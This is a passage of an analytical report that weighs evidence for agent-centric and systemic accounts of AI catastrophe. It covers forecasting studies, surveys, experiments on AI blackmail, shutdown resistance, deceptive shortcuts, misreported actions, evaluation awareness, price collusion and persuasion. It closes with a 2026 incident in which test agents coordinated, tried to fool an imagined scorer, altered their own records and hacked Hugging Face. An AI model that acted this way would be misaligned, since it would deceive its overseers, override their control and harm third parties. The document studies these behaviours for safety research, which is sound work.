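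For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content AI produces, how common and deep relationships between people and AI become, and how ideas spread as AI plays a larger role in spreading them. They also want tests of whether the leading models can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies, since most existing tests concern mathematics and science. The political measures include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic procedures still affect what governments do. The complexity of legislation would roughly indicate whether people can understand the law.

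Because failures in one area can spread to others, researchers would look for early signs of feedback between areas. They could start with lobbying and financial regulation, where money turns into political influence and AI systems may come to do much of the work.

Most of these statistics would be hard to interpret, as the paper partly acknowledges. It says that there is often no external reference point for how well a system serves people, and lists as an open question how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Measuring AI's share of GDP would require deciding how much of a lawyer's fee to attribute to AI when she drafts a contract with an AI assistant. Unsupervised spending would include the investor Davidson imagines, who lets his AI systems trade without checking on them but keeps all the profit. Tax codes were long and obscure before AI systems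 helped to write them, so those features alone would not be evidence of AI's influence.

The larger problem for choosing between the accounts is that nearly all of these statistics measure how much people have handed over to AI. An AI system that sought power could also gain more of it in an economy where AI made most decisions, so a rising AI share of GDP shows growing exposure to both dangers. The best of these measures is whether democratic procedures still work, because it concerns what people can still bring about. A researcher could compare what majorities want with what governments do, before and after ministries adopt AI.

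None of these statistics shows whether people could regain lost influence, which matters for permanent disempowerment as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it. A drill could test this directly. Once a year, a tax authority might switch off its AI system for a week, or order it to apply a rule it had advised against. If the system copied itself elsewhere or misreported what it was doing, that would favour the agent-centric account. If it complied but the staff couldn't assess any returns, that would favour the systemic account. If it complied and the staff managed, even slowly, both accounts would look a little less likely for that institution.

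### Hidden evidence

The agent-centric account predicts that the most dangerous systems will be hard to detect. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the main arguments for this account, and one of the works it covers predicts that training on human feedback will encourage "situationally-aware reward hacking". A system that learned to do this would behave well wherever its trainers were looking, so its good behaviour under observation would show little about its goals.

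Evidence can count against the agent-centric account, although some people complain that nothing could, since misconduct confirms it and good behaviour is only what a clever deceiver would show. By the rules of probability, if finding hidden aims would make the account more likely, then looking for them and finding none must make it less likely. How much less likely depends on how good the search is.

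Suppose again, for illustration, that agents have hidden aims with probability 0.5 under the agent-centric account and 0.1 under the systemic one. If investigators would certainly find such aims and they find none, even odds become 5 to 9, and the probability of the agent-centric account falls from 50% to about 36%. If investigators would find them only one time in five, it falls to about 48%. A clean record from weak monitors is therefore almost no evidence against the agent-centric account, and years of clean records from the same monitors may not add much, because they miss the same things each year.

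Investigators could improve the search without relying on the agent's cooperation by examining a model's internal workings, or by planting hidden aims in a model and seeing how often a second team finds them. The second method measures the detection rate, although a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Models can also sometimes detect when researchers are testing them, which is another reason to want evidence from ordinary use.

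Evidence for the systemic account has the opposite problem. Nobody needs to conceal it, because it can look like the benefits people hope to get from AI. In the milder form of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows quickly, people remain rich in absolute terms, crime and petty corruption fall, and public services work better. A woman who lets an assistant choose her insurer, her doctor and her children's school saves many hours and may get better results. Surveys would correctly record that she is satisfied, but they would not measure whether the insurers, doctors and schools still have any reason to care what she thinks.

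Davidson expects people to notice slow losses before it is too late. But in the strongest opposing case he builds in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, AI systems become more accurate on questions people can check while playing down future risks, and people ignore rigorous studies showing that their AI misleads them. Those systems would score well on honesty tests that use questions with known answers.

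Much of the evidence may be missing, and a single percentage doesn't show how much. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Their answers can be used to calculate a "belief", roughly the share of the evidence that supports the risk, and a "plausibility", the share that doesn't count against it. If a fifth of an expert's evidence supported the agent-centric account, a tenth counted against it and the rest could go either way, her belief would be 20% and her plausibility 90%. Another expert might have a belief of 50% and a plausibility of 60%. Both might say "55%" when asked for one number, but the first has much more to gain from better monitoring.

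### Both accounts at once

The dangers described by the two accounts could make each other worse. The worked example treated the accounts as rivals, which is easy to do because they are defined by what a catastrophe would *mainly* come from. Davidson accepts that competition can make misaligned AI much harder to handle, because a company under pressure has less time to investigate odd behaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that dependence on AI can weaken an institution's protection against disasters, and that a disaster can speed up the loss of human influence. For example, a country whose power grid had just failed might give an AI system emergency authority and find it difficult to take back.

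If both dangers can be real, evidence of scheming agents is a good reason to worry about agents but a fairly poor reason to stop worrying about competition. Suppose, again only for illustration, that someone gives a probability of one third to the agent-centric danger alone, one third to the systemic danger alone and one third to both. She then learns that agents have pursued hidden aims, which she thought had a probability of 0.5 if the agent-centric danger exists and 0.1 otherwise. Her probability that the agent-centric danger is real rises from 67% to 91%, and her probability that the systemic danger is real falls from 67% to 55%. If she had instead assumed that exactly one of the dangers was real, with even odds, the same discovery would have reduced her probability for the systemic danger from 50% to 17%.

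It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If a second laboratory reports hidden aims a month after the first report moved the odds to 5 to 3, multiplying by 5 again would give 25 to 3, or about 89%. That would be right if the two findings were independent. But if the second laboratory copied the first team's test and used it on a model trained on similar data, its report was likely under either account once the first had appeared, and the odds should hardly move. Economic statistics carry the same risk, because a fall in wages, a fall in labour's share of income and a rise in profits may all reflect one event.

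### A search for cruxes

The most careful attempt to find observations that would change people's minds about AI risk is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The study ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were specialists. The worried participants were specialists recommended by the effective altruism community, many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

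For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and talked in pairs by video. They produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts and four into questions for longer study. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

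The researchers scored each question in two ways. Its "value of information" is how much a person expects her own estimate to change when she learns the answer, and its "value of discrimination" is how much two people expect their *disagreement* to shrink. To illustrate the first, they describe Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If that happened, she would raise her risk estimate to 28%, and if it didn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. She expects to gain only about 2% as much information from this question as from learning whether the catastrophe will happen, but by the study's standards it was a good question.

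A question can score badly even if one of its answers would be very strong evidence. The sceptics said that two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%. But they put the chance of those incidents at only about 0.2%, so the question had almost no expected value to them. Likewise, some of the strongest warning signs in the table above may never appear, and a moderate one that is sure to give a result may be a better use of a researcher's time.

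Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, and the sceptics' was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%. After that, the worried participants cared most about war between major powers and the progress of alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI that interfered in an election or had to be shut down for seeking power.

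The question that most reduced disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR, then called ARC Evals, assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. This was the most effective question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant.

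Even so, it would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between the median pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael. Yael would move from 22.9% to 30.5% if the answer was yes and to 19.4% if it was no. Blake would stay within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 0.20% either way. A yes would therefore push the two further apart, and the expected reduction in disagreement comes from the chance of a no. Yael's forecasts imply that a yes is about 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe will happen as if it won't. Blake's imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

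The forecasts are more than three years old and now matter mainly as a demonstration of the method. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later presented the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025). *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also acknowledges the problem of overlapping evidence, saying that the events are presumably not independent and that the researchers don't know how people would respond to several of them together.

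Economic evidence may still help to distinguish the two accounts, even though the question of whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no value to the median member of either group. The study counted something as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or collapsed to a population below one million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It would not have counted a rich world in which people were comfortable but powerless. The question was also about the speed of growth, while the systemic account is about who directs the economy and whom it serves.

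The study's question about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future came closer to the systemic account. The median answers were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. A commenter on the summary asked whether displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers that really do represent their interests. The wording leaves this unclear, and supporters of the two accounts would probably disagree about whether it should. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as very low well-being, the median probabilities were much closer, at 40% and 30%. The two groups therefore disagreed less about whether AI would eventually do great harm than about how soon and in what form.

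### Surveys that ask how it would happen

Early surveys asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe was, but not how it would happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012 to 2014 in which philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields put the chance at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. It notes that people who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

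*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 which scenarios were most likely, and 75 replied. The respondents disagreed considerably, and most were unsure of their own estimates, so even specialists who took the risk seriously had no agreed threat model. The survey concluded that the scenarios needed much more scrutiny.

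They also advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the scenarios overlapped. A respondent who expected an influence-seeking system to gain power during a war between AI-equipped states would have had trouble deciding which scenario to assign that probability to. One question also combined harm from using AI too much with harm from using it too little. The authors justified this by saying that humanity could have avoided either harm by making different decisions about AI, but someone testing the systemic account would want to measure the two separately.

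*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Likelihood ratios can help with factual and causal premises, but they can't settle whether an AI system that obeys a ministry at citizens' expense is "aligned", or whether a comfortable life without self-government would be a catastrophe. People who differ on those points may still disagree after reading the same statistics.

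*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the newest survey to ask about causes, questioned language models using the wording of a 2023 survey of AI experts, which asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A single probability for that question covers both accounts, so the newer survey also asked about the primary cause, with "AI race" and "rogue AI" among the possible answers. But its description of the race includes both competition that leads people to deploy unsafe AI and evolutionary pressure among AIs that ends with humanity displaced, and an agent-centric catastrophe could begin in either way. The models also learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their answers mostly repeat the human debate and shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

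## Controlled experiments on AI models

Researchers can change one thing about an AI system's situation, leave everything else alone and see whether its behaviour changes. They can't stage a catastrophe in a laboratory, but they can test some of the steps that would lead to one, such as whether an agent breaks rules to avoid shutdown or becomes less honest when it has to win customers.

### Tests for deliberate misconduct

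The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They assigned language models jobs at fictional companies and then gave them a reason to act against their employer, such as a plan to replace the model. Some models used blackmail or leaked information, although nobody had told them to.

Later tests found much less blackmail. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 agents and recorded blackmail in 0.3% of cases. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that no model took the harmful action in 48 runs of two of Anthropic's scenarios. The models may have learned from scenarios that had been public for months, and *Narration-of-Thought* recommends harder, less public ones.

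Other misconduct was more common. In *The Shadow Self*, agents resisted shutdown in 15.8% of cases and deceived people in 37.0%. They usually justified the deception as a way to get the task done. An agent that invents sales figures to finish a report on time creates a serious problem for its employer, but it isn't trying to gain power.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied when agents take such shortcuts, using seven workplace tasks that each had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It could scale the service down and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to disable the controls that would shut a machine down.

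Each task came in eight versions, and ten models attempted every version three times. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The table breaks down the 86 cases by version. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the first and last counts, and the rest follow from the differences and the total they report.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
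| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents broke the rules mainly when they had no other way to finish the task, and raising the stakes made no difference. Judging from the records, the agent appears to have taken the shortcut to complete its assigned task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 instead reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

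Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Some agents also misreported their actions, and one described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. An agent that planned its misconduct carefully might be expected to behave better under monitoring. These agents did not, but four cases against six is far too few to be conclusive.

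The results still give the agent-centric account some support. Its supporters have long argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents will tend to take certain steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, because those steps are useful for almost any goal. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, as instrumental convergence predicts. But an agent that takes a permitted shortcut is very different from one that seeks resources for a purpose of its own.

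*SysAdmin* (2026) reports an even lower rate of power-seeking. An AI judge flagged it in 1.82% of cases across seven leading models, and the true rate may be lower because human reviewers disagreed with 11 of the judge's positive verdicts. The test readily detected power-seeking when the researchers told models outright to seek power, so an inability to detect it can't explain the low rate.

The largest study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 responses from 23 models in 11 workplace scenarios. They varied twelve features of each scenario, six of which should matter to an agent that plans strategically, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and people's. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, should matter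 less.

The two sets of features explained misconduct about equally well, and the strategic ones did not change in importance as models became more capable. Goal conflicts generally increased misconduct, as expected. But it made little difference whether the misconduct would achieve anything, which should matter a great deal to a power-seeking agent. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, although they acknowledge that the models may have missed the subtle cues.

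Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that if a scenario has been rewritten until a model misbehaves, almost any further change might stop the misconduct. Suppose a researcher does this with a scenario in which a company threatens to replace its AI system, then removes the threat, and the misconduct stops. This result would not show that the model was protecting itself. Misconduct was so rare in Järviniemi and colleagues' own first scenarios that they had to revise them to produce any. They reduced the problem by testing changes on randomly chosen combinations of features and models.

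Together, these tests are weak evidence for the systemic account. Low rates of misconduct are expected under that account and only slightly surprising under the agent-centric account, which is mostly about systems more capable than these.

### When models recognise a test

All these studies assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them, can make that assumption false. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internals are open to researchers and found that some layers in each model represented tests and ordinary use differently.

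*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two reasons why behaviour might depend on such signs. A model may have become used to the style of test questions and perform worse on anything else, which is an ordinary weakness of machine learning. Or it may use the signs to pursue one objective in tests and another outside them. The agent-centric account predicts only the second, but both produce the same good test score.

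Recognising a test can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. A measured misconduct rate of 1.82% would then mean that it misbehaves about 18% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Tests can also exaggerate the danger. A model given an implausible story about blackmail may play the villain because the story seems to call for one.

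Researchers can search what models write for signs that they are aware of being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases in 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of them the agent didn't take the shortcut. But researchers can't detect a suspicion this way if the model never writes it down. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the most recent Claude models recognised tests most often among the models whose reasoning they could read consistently. A conflict between the AI's goals and people's made recognition more likely, so a feature that makes a scenario informative can also reveal that it is a test.

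Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims, greatly reduced covert misconduct in tests. The trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were being tested, which made it hard to tell how much of the improvement was real. The same doubt applies to the alignment scores in system cards, which developers publish with new models. A good score from a model that often recognises tests does little to distinguish the agent-centric account from the systemic one.

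### Whether failures are coherent

To take power, an AI system would have to pursue the same wrong goal through a long series of steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' mistakes look anything like that. They gave models the same question many times and compared the wrong answers. If a model always picks the same wrong answer, its error is consistent, which statisticians call bias. If its answers are scattered, the error is variance. The two add up to the total:

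error = bias² + variance

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes show no consistent pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their mistakes became. Because hard questions take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more erratic but about as accurate.

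On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the larger models tended to be more erratic, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

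The paper predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If this is right, the agent-centric account loses some support. The systemic account gains only because its rival has become less likely. Such accidents don't support it directly, because it mainly concerns AI that works well enough for people to depend on.

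But error-incoherence is a poor measure of the danger the agent-centric account describes. It is a share of total error, so it can rise while both kinds of error fall. It also compares separate attempts at a task, so an agent that carried out a careful theft in one attempt out of twenty and worked honestly in the rest would count as erratic, even though it acted coherently throughout the theft. A company that runs thousands of copies would have many such thefts.

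The tasks also had well-defined right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the training objectives for them were seriously wrong. The researchers worry that if developers do train a system towards the wrong objective, consistent error would come to dominate as the system improves. Their experiments did not test this case, which is close to the agent-centric scenario. They found that averaging several attempts makes answers steadier, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

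### Training models to win customers and votes

Most experiments so far involve a single AI system. Testing the systemic account requires experiments that change the incentives. In each of these experiments, it matters whether the AI acted against its operator's wishes.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, a Qwen and a Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social-media posts about the news. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the two models on the winners. The trained models won more often, but their messages usually became less honest. In one example, a trained model's sales pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

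Harmful content increased for nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. On social media, disinformation from the Qwen model rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The same training method reduced the Llama model's disinformation from 7.78% to 5.53% of posts. In sales, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.27% of pitches for one model and from 2.28% to 2.60% for the other.

El and Zou summarise the sales result as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The gain appears to carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

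The models were told to stay truthful, so in one sense they disobeyed. But they did what their training had rewarded, and a seller who cared only about sales would have been pleased with the result. This fits the systemic account quite well. The evidence is weaker, though, because El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, and training a model to write persuasively might make it less truthful even if it had no rivals.

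*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of competition. The same models debated with and without a prompt that set them against one another. They became boastful, inflammatory and aggressive with the prompt, but showed little more than mild exaggeration otherwise. But the prompt told them to compete, so some of this behavior may have been obedience. Some models also reacted much more strongly than others, so competition alone doesn't determine the result.

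Dishonesty doesn't always help an agent compete. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) often deceived without being told they could. Explicit permission to deceive raised the amount of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 on the study's scale, but GPT-5 didn't win more bids. Moderate deception worked better than constant lying. In a market, crude lies might therefore fail while subtler ones, which customers are less likely to notice, still succeed.

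### Pricing agents that learn not to compete

Pricing experiments offer the clearest case of harm from AI that serves its operator. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in simulated markets with only a few firms. Without being told to collude, the models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. One reason was that they avoided price cuts that could start a price war. An agent has little reason to cut its price first if it expects its rivals to respond with cuts of their own.

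*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces the work back to a 2020 economics study by Calvano and colleagues, in which simpler programs that learned by trial and error also arrived at high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language model agents decided how much of several products to supply and divided the market among themselves.

In these experiments, each firm makes more money and customers pay more, although no agent has disobeyed anyone. Testing each agent for loyalty to its own firm would not reveal the problem. A regulator who read the agents' instructions might also miss it, because Fish and colleagues showed that innocuous-looking phrases can substantially change price levels.

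The results show that a harmful outcome can emerge from several obedient systems, as the systemic account requires, but they don't show people losing control. Human managers can also keep prices high by watching their rivals, and competition authorities have long dealt with that. The extra profit goes to the firms' owners, so the finding fits power concentration at least as well. It is weak to moderate evidence for the systemic account over the agent-centric one.

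### AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

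The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with help from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI had been more persuasive largely because it made more factual claims, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 under the restriction.

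In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The effects of persuasion mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on returning participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

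The AI did what the researchers asked throughout, so persuasion is another capability that can do harm without disobedience. A misaligned system could use it on the people who oversee it, a company could use it to sell things, and a government could use it to stay in office. The likelihood ratio between the two accounts is therefore close to 1. Hackenburg and colleagues give a good deal of attention to power concentration, because the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which causes those systems argue for.

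The experiments bear on the dispute about culture between Kulveit's side and its critics. One critic hoped that groups friendly to human control could compete successfully with 1% of the content. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how often people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is, which makes a 1% share look small. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

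### Whether AI can repair its own faults

Davidson doubted that AI would stay partly misaligned for long, because companies could use it for alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested an early version of this idea. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and used the score to plan the next attempt. They weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

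The agents reduced all ten faults. Chen and colleagues scored the best methods on a test the agents had never seen, to check that the agents had not just learned to pass particular tests, and the improvement carried over. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general ability on any of three tests, so the repairs did little damage to capability, at least as far as those tests could measure. This is some evidence against a large alignment tax.

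Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150, so luck will have inflated it.

The researchers confirmed cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In most cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Davidson expected people to notice if AIs doing safety research hacked their rewards, and here they did. But Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that do.

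In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It reached an alignment score of 65% after about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. This is a small example of one AI system helping to align a more capable one, as Davidson expects. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten faults.

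The harder part of this crux is whether AI can fix faults that people can't easily check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no system sabotages it. Much alignment research involves vague questions that no test can settle, so a mistake that convinces both people and AI could survive every review. Developers would then release a misaligned system while believing they had aligned it.

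The evidence therefore supports Davidson for faults that researchers already know how to measure. The list of ten leaves out some of the faults that matter most for gradual disempowerment, such as an adviser's tendency to slowly make its user less able to manage without it. A company might also have little reason to look for that fault, since the user's dependence would keep them coming back.

### The missing experiment

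None of these studies varies both the AI model and competitive pressure while people decide how much to delegate. A researcher could do so with simulated insurance companies. Volunteers would manage the companies for a share of the profits, and AI agents would handle the claims. Some companies would be guaranteed their customers, while others would have five rivals and lose customers to the cheapest.

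In the first half of the experiment, every company would use the same carefully audited model, and only the competition would change. In the second half, the competition would stay the same and the researcher would replace the model with one that has a planted preference for low payouts. The outcome would be the number of valid claims refused. These figures are invented to show how one might read the results:

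| Valid claims refused per 1,000 | Guaranteed customers | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 2 | 6 |
| Model with a planted preference | 6 | 40 |

Refusals triple along the top row, where competition is added and the model stays the same. This would be a systemic effect if the agents had followed their managers' instructions. Refusals also triple down the first column, where the model changes and there is no competition. Each change adds only four refusals on its own, but both together add 38, so each danger would be making the other worse. If the top row had stayed at 2, competition would look harmless in this kind of work as long as the model was sound.

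The researcher would need to be careful about what "competition" includes. *DecepEval* (2026), a set of tests for deception by AI agents, separates four conditions that may encourage it: the threat of bad consequences, the prospect of a reward, weak checks and conflicting objectives. A company that is losing customers may create all four at once by warning that the contract is at risk, rewarding low payouts, dismissing the staff who reviewed decisions and asking for answers that are both fast and accurate. Keeping the number of reviewers fixed in some companies would show how much of the harm came from weaker checks.

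The managers have to be real people because the systemic account is partly about what people choose to hand over. The researcher would record how many decisions the managers still checked each week, and whether those with rivals stopped checking sooner. After several months, the researcher would switch the agents off and ask the managers to settle claims themselves, to test whether they had forgotten how. An afternoon would be too short for that to happen.

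## Reported incidents involving AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident avoids one weakness of laboratory studies, where researchers can rewrite a scenario until the agents misbehave. But researchers can't repeat the incident with one condition changed, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI or people it invited in.

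### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

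OpenAI chose the study period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mention it. One removal they mention concerns how the main model was trained and used, which someone comparing the two accounts would want to know. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

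The evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to assistants, which were agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent responsible had disguised it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the assistants were lying but doubt that they would have noticed if they were. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

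The investigation is a small example of the dependence that the systemic account describes. The investigators had specific reasons to distrust GPT-5.6 Sol but relied on it because they could not have finished in time without it.

### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way, which makes those tasks impossible. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, some for days, and meant each one to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

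On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a software store that other agents could reach. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of each attempt and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to evade the one they imagined. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to break with easier ones, to find out how the scorer worked, and to alter the records of what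 they had done.

One agent directed much of this work. The agent that started the board sent it a file of notes and let it take over because it had the same task and much more time left. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some experiments were likely to make an agent fail its own task or crash, and recruiters looked for volunteers who had little time left. One agent with plenty of time hesitated, then agreed after others told it to make the sacrifice, reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero.

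The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. An agent found working login credentials on 10 July and a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers early the next day. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for a monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them.

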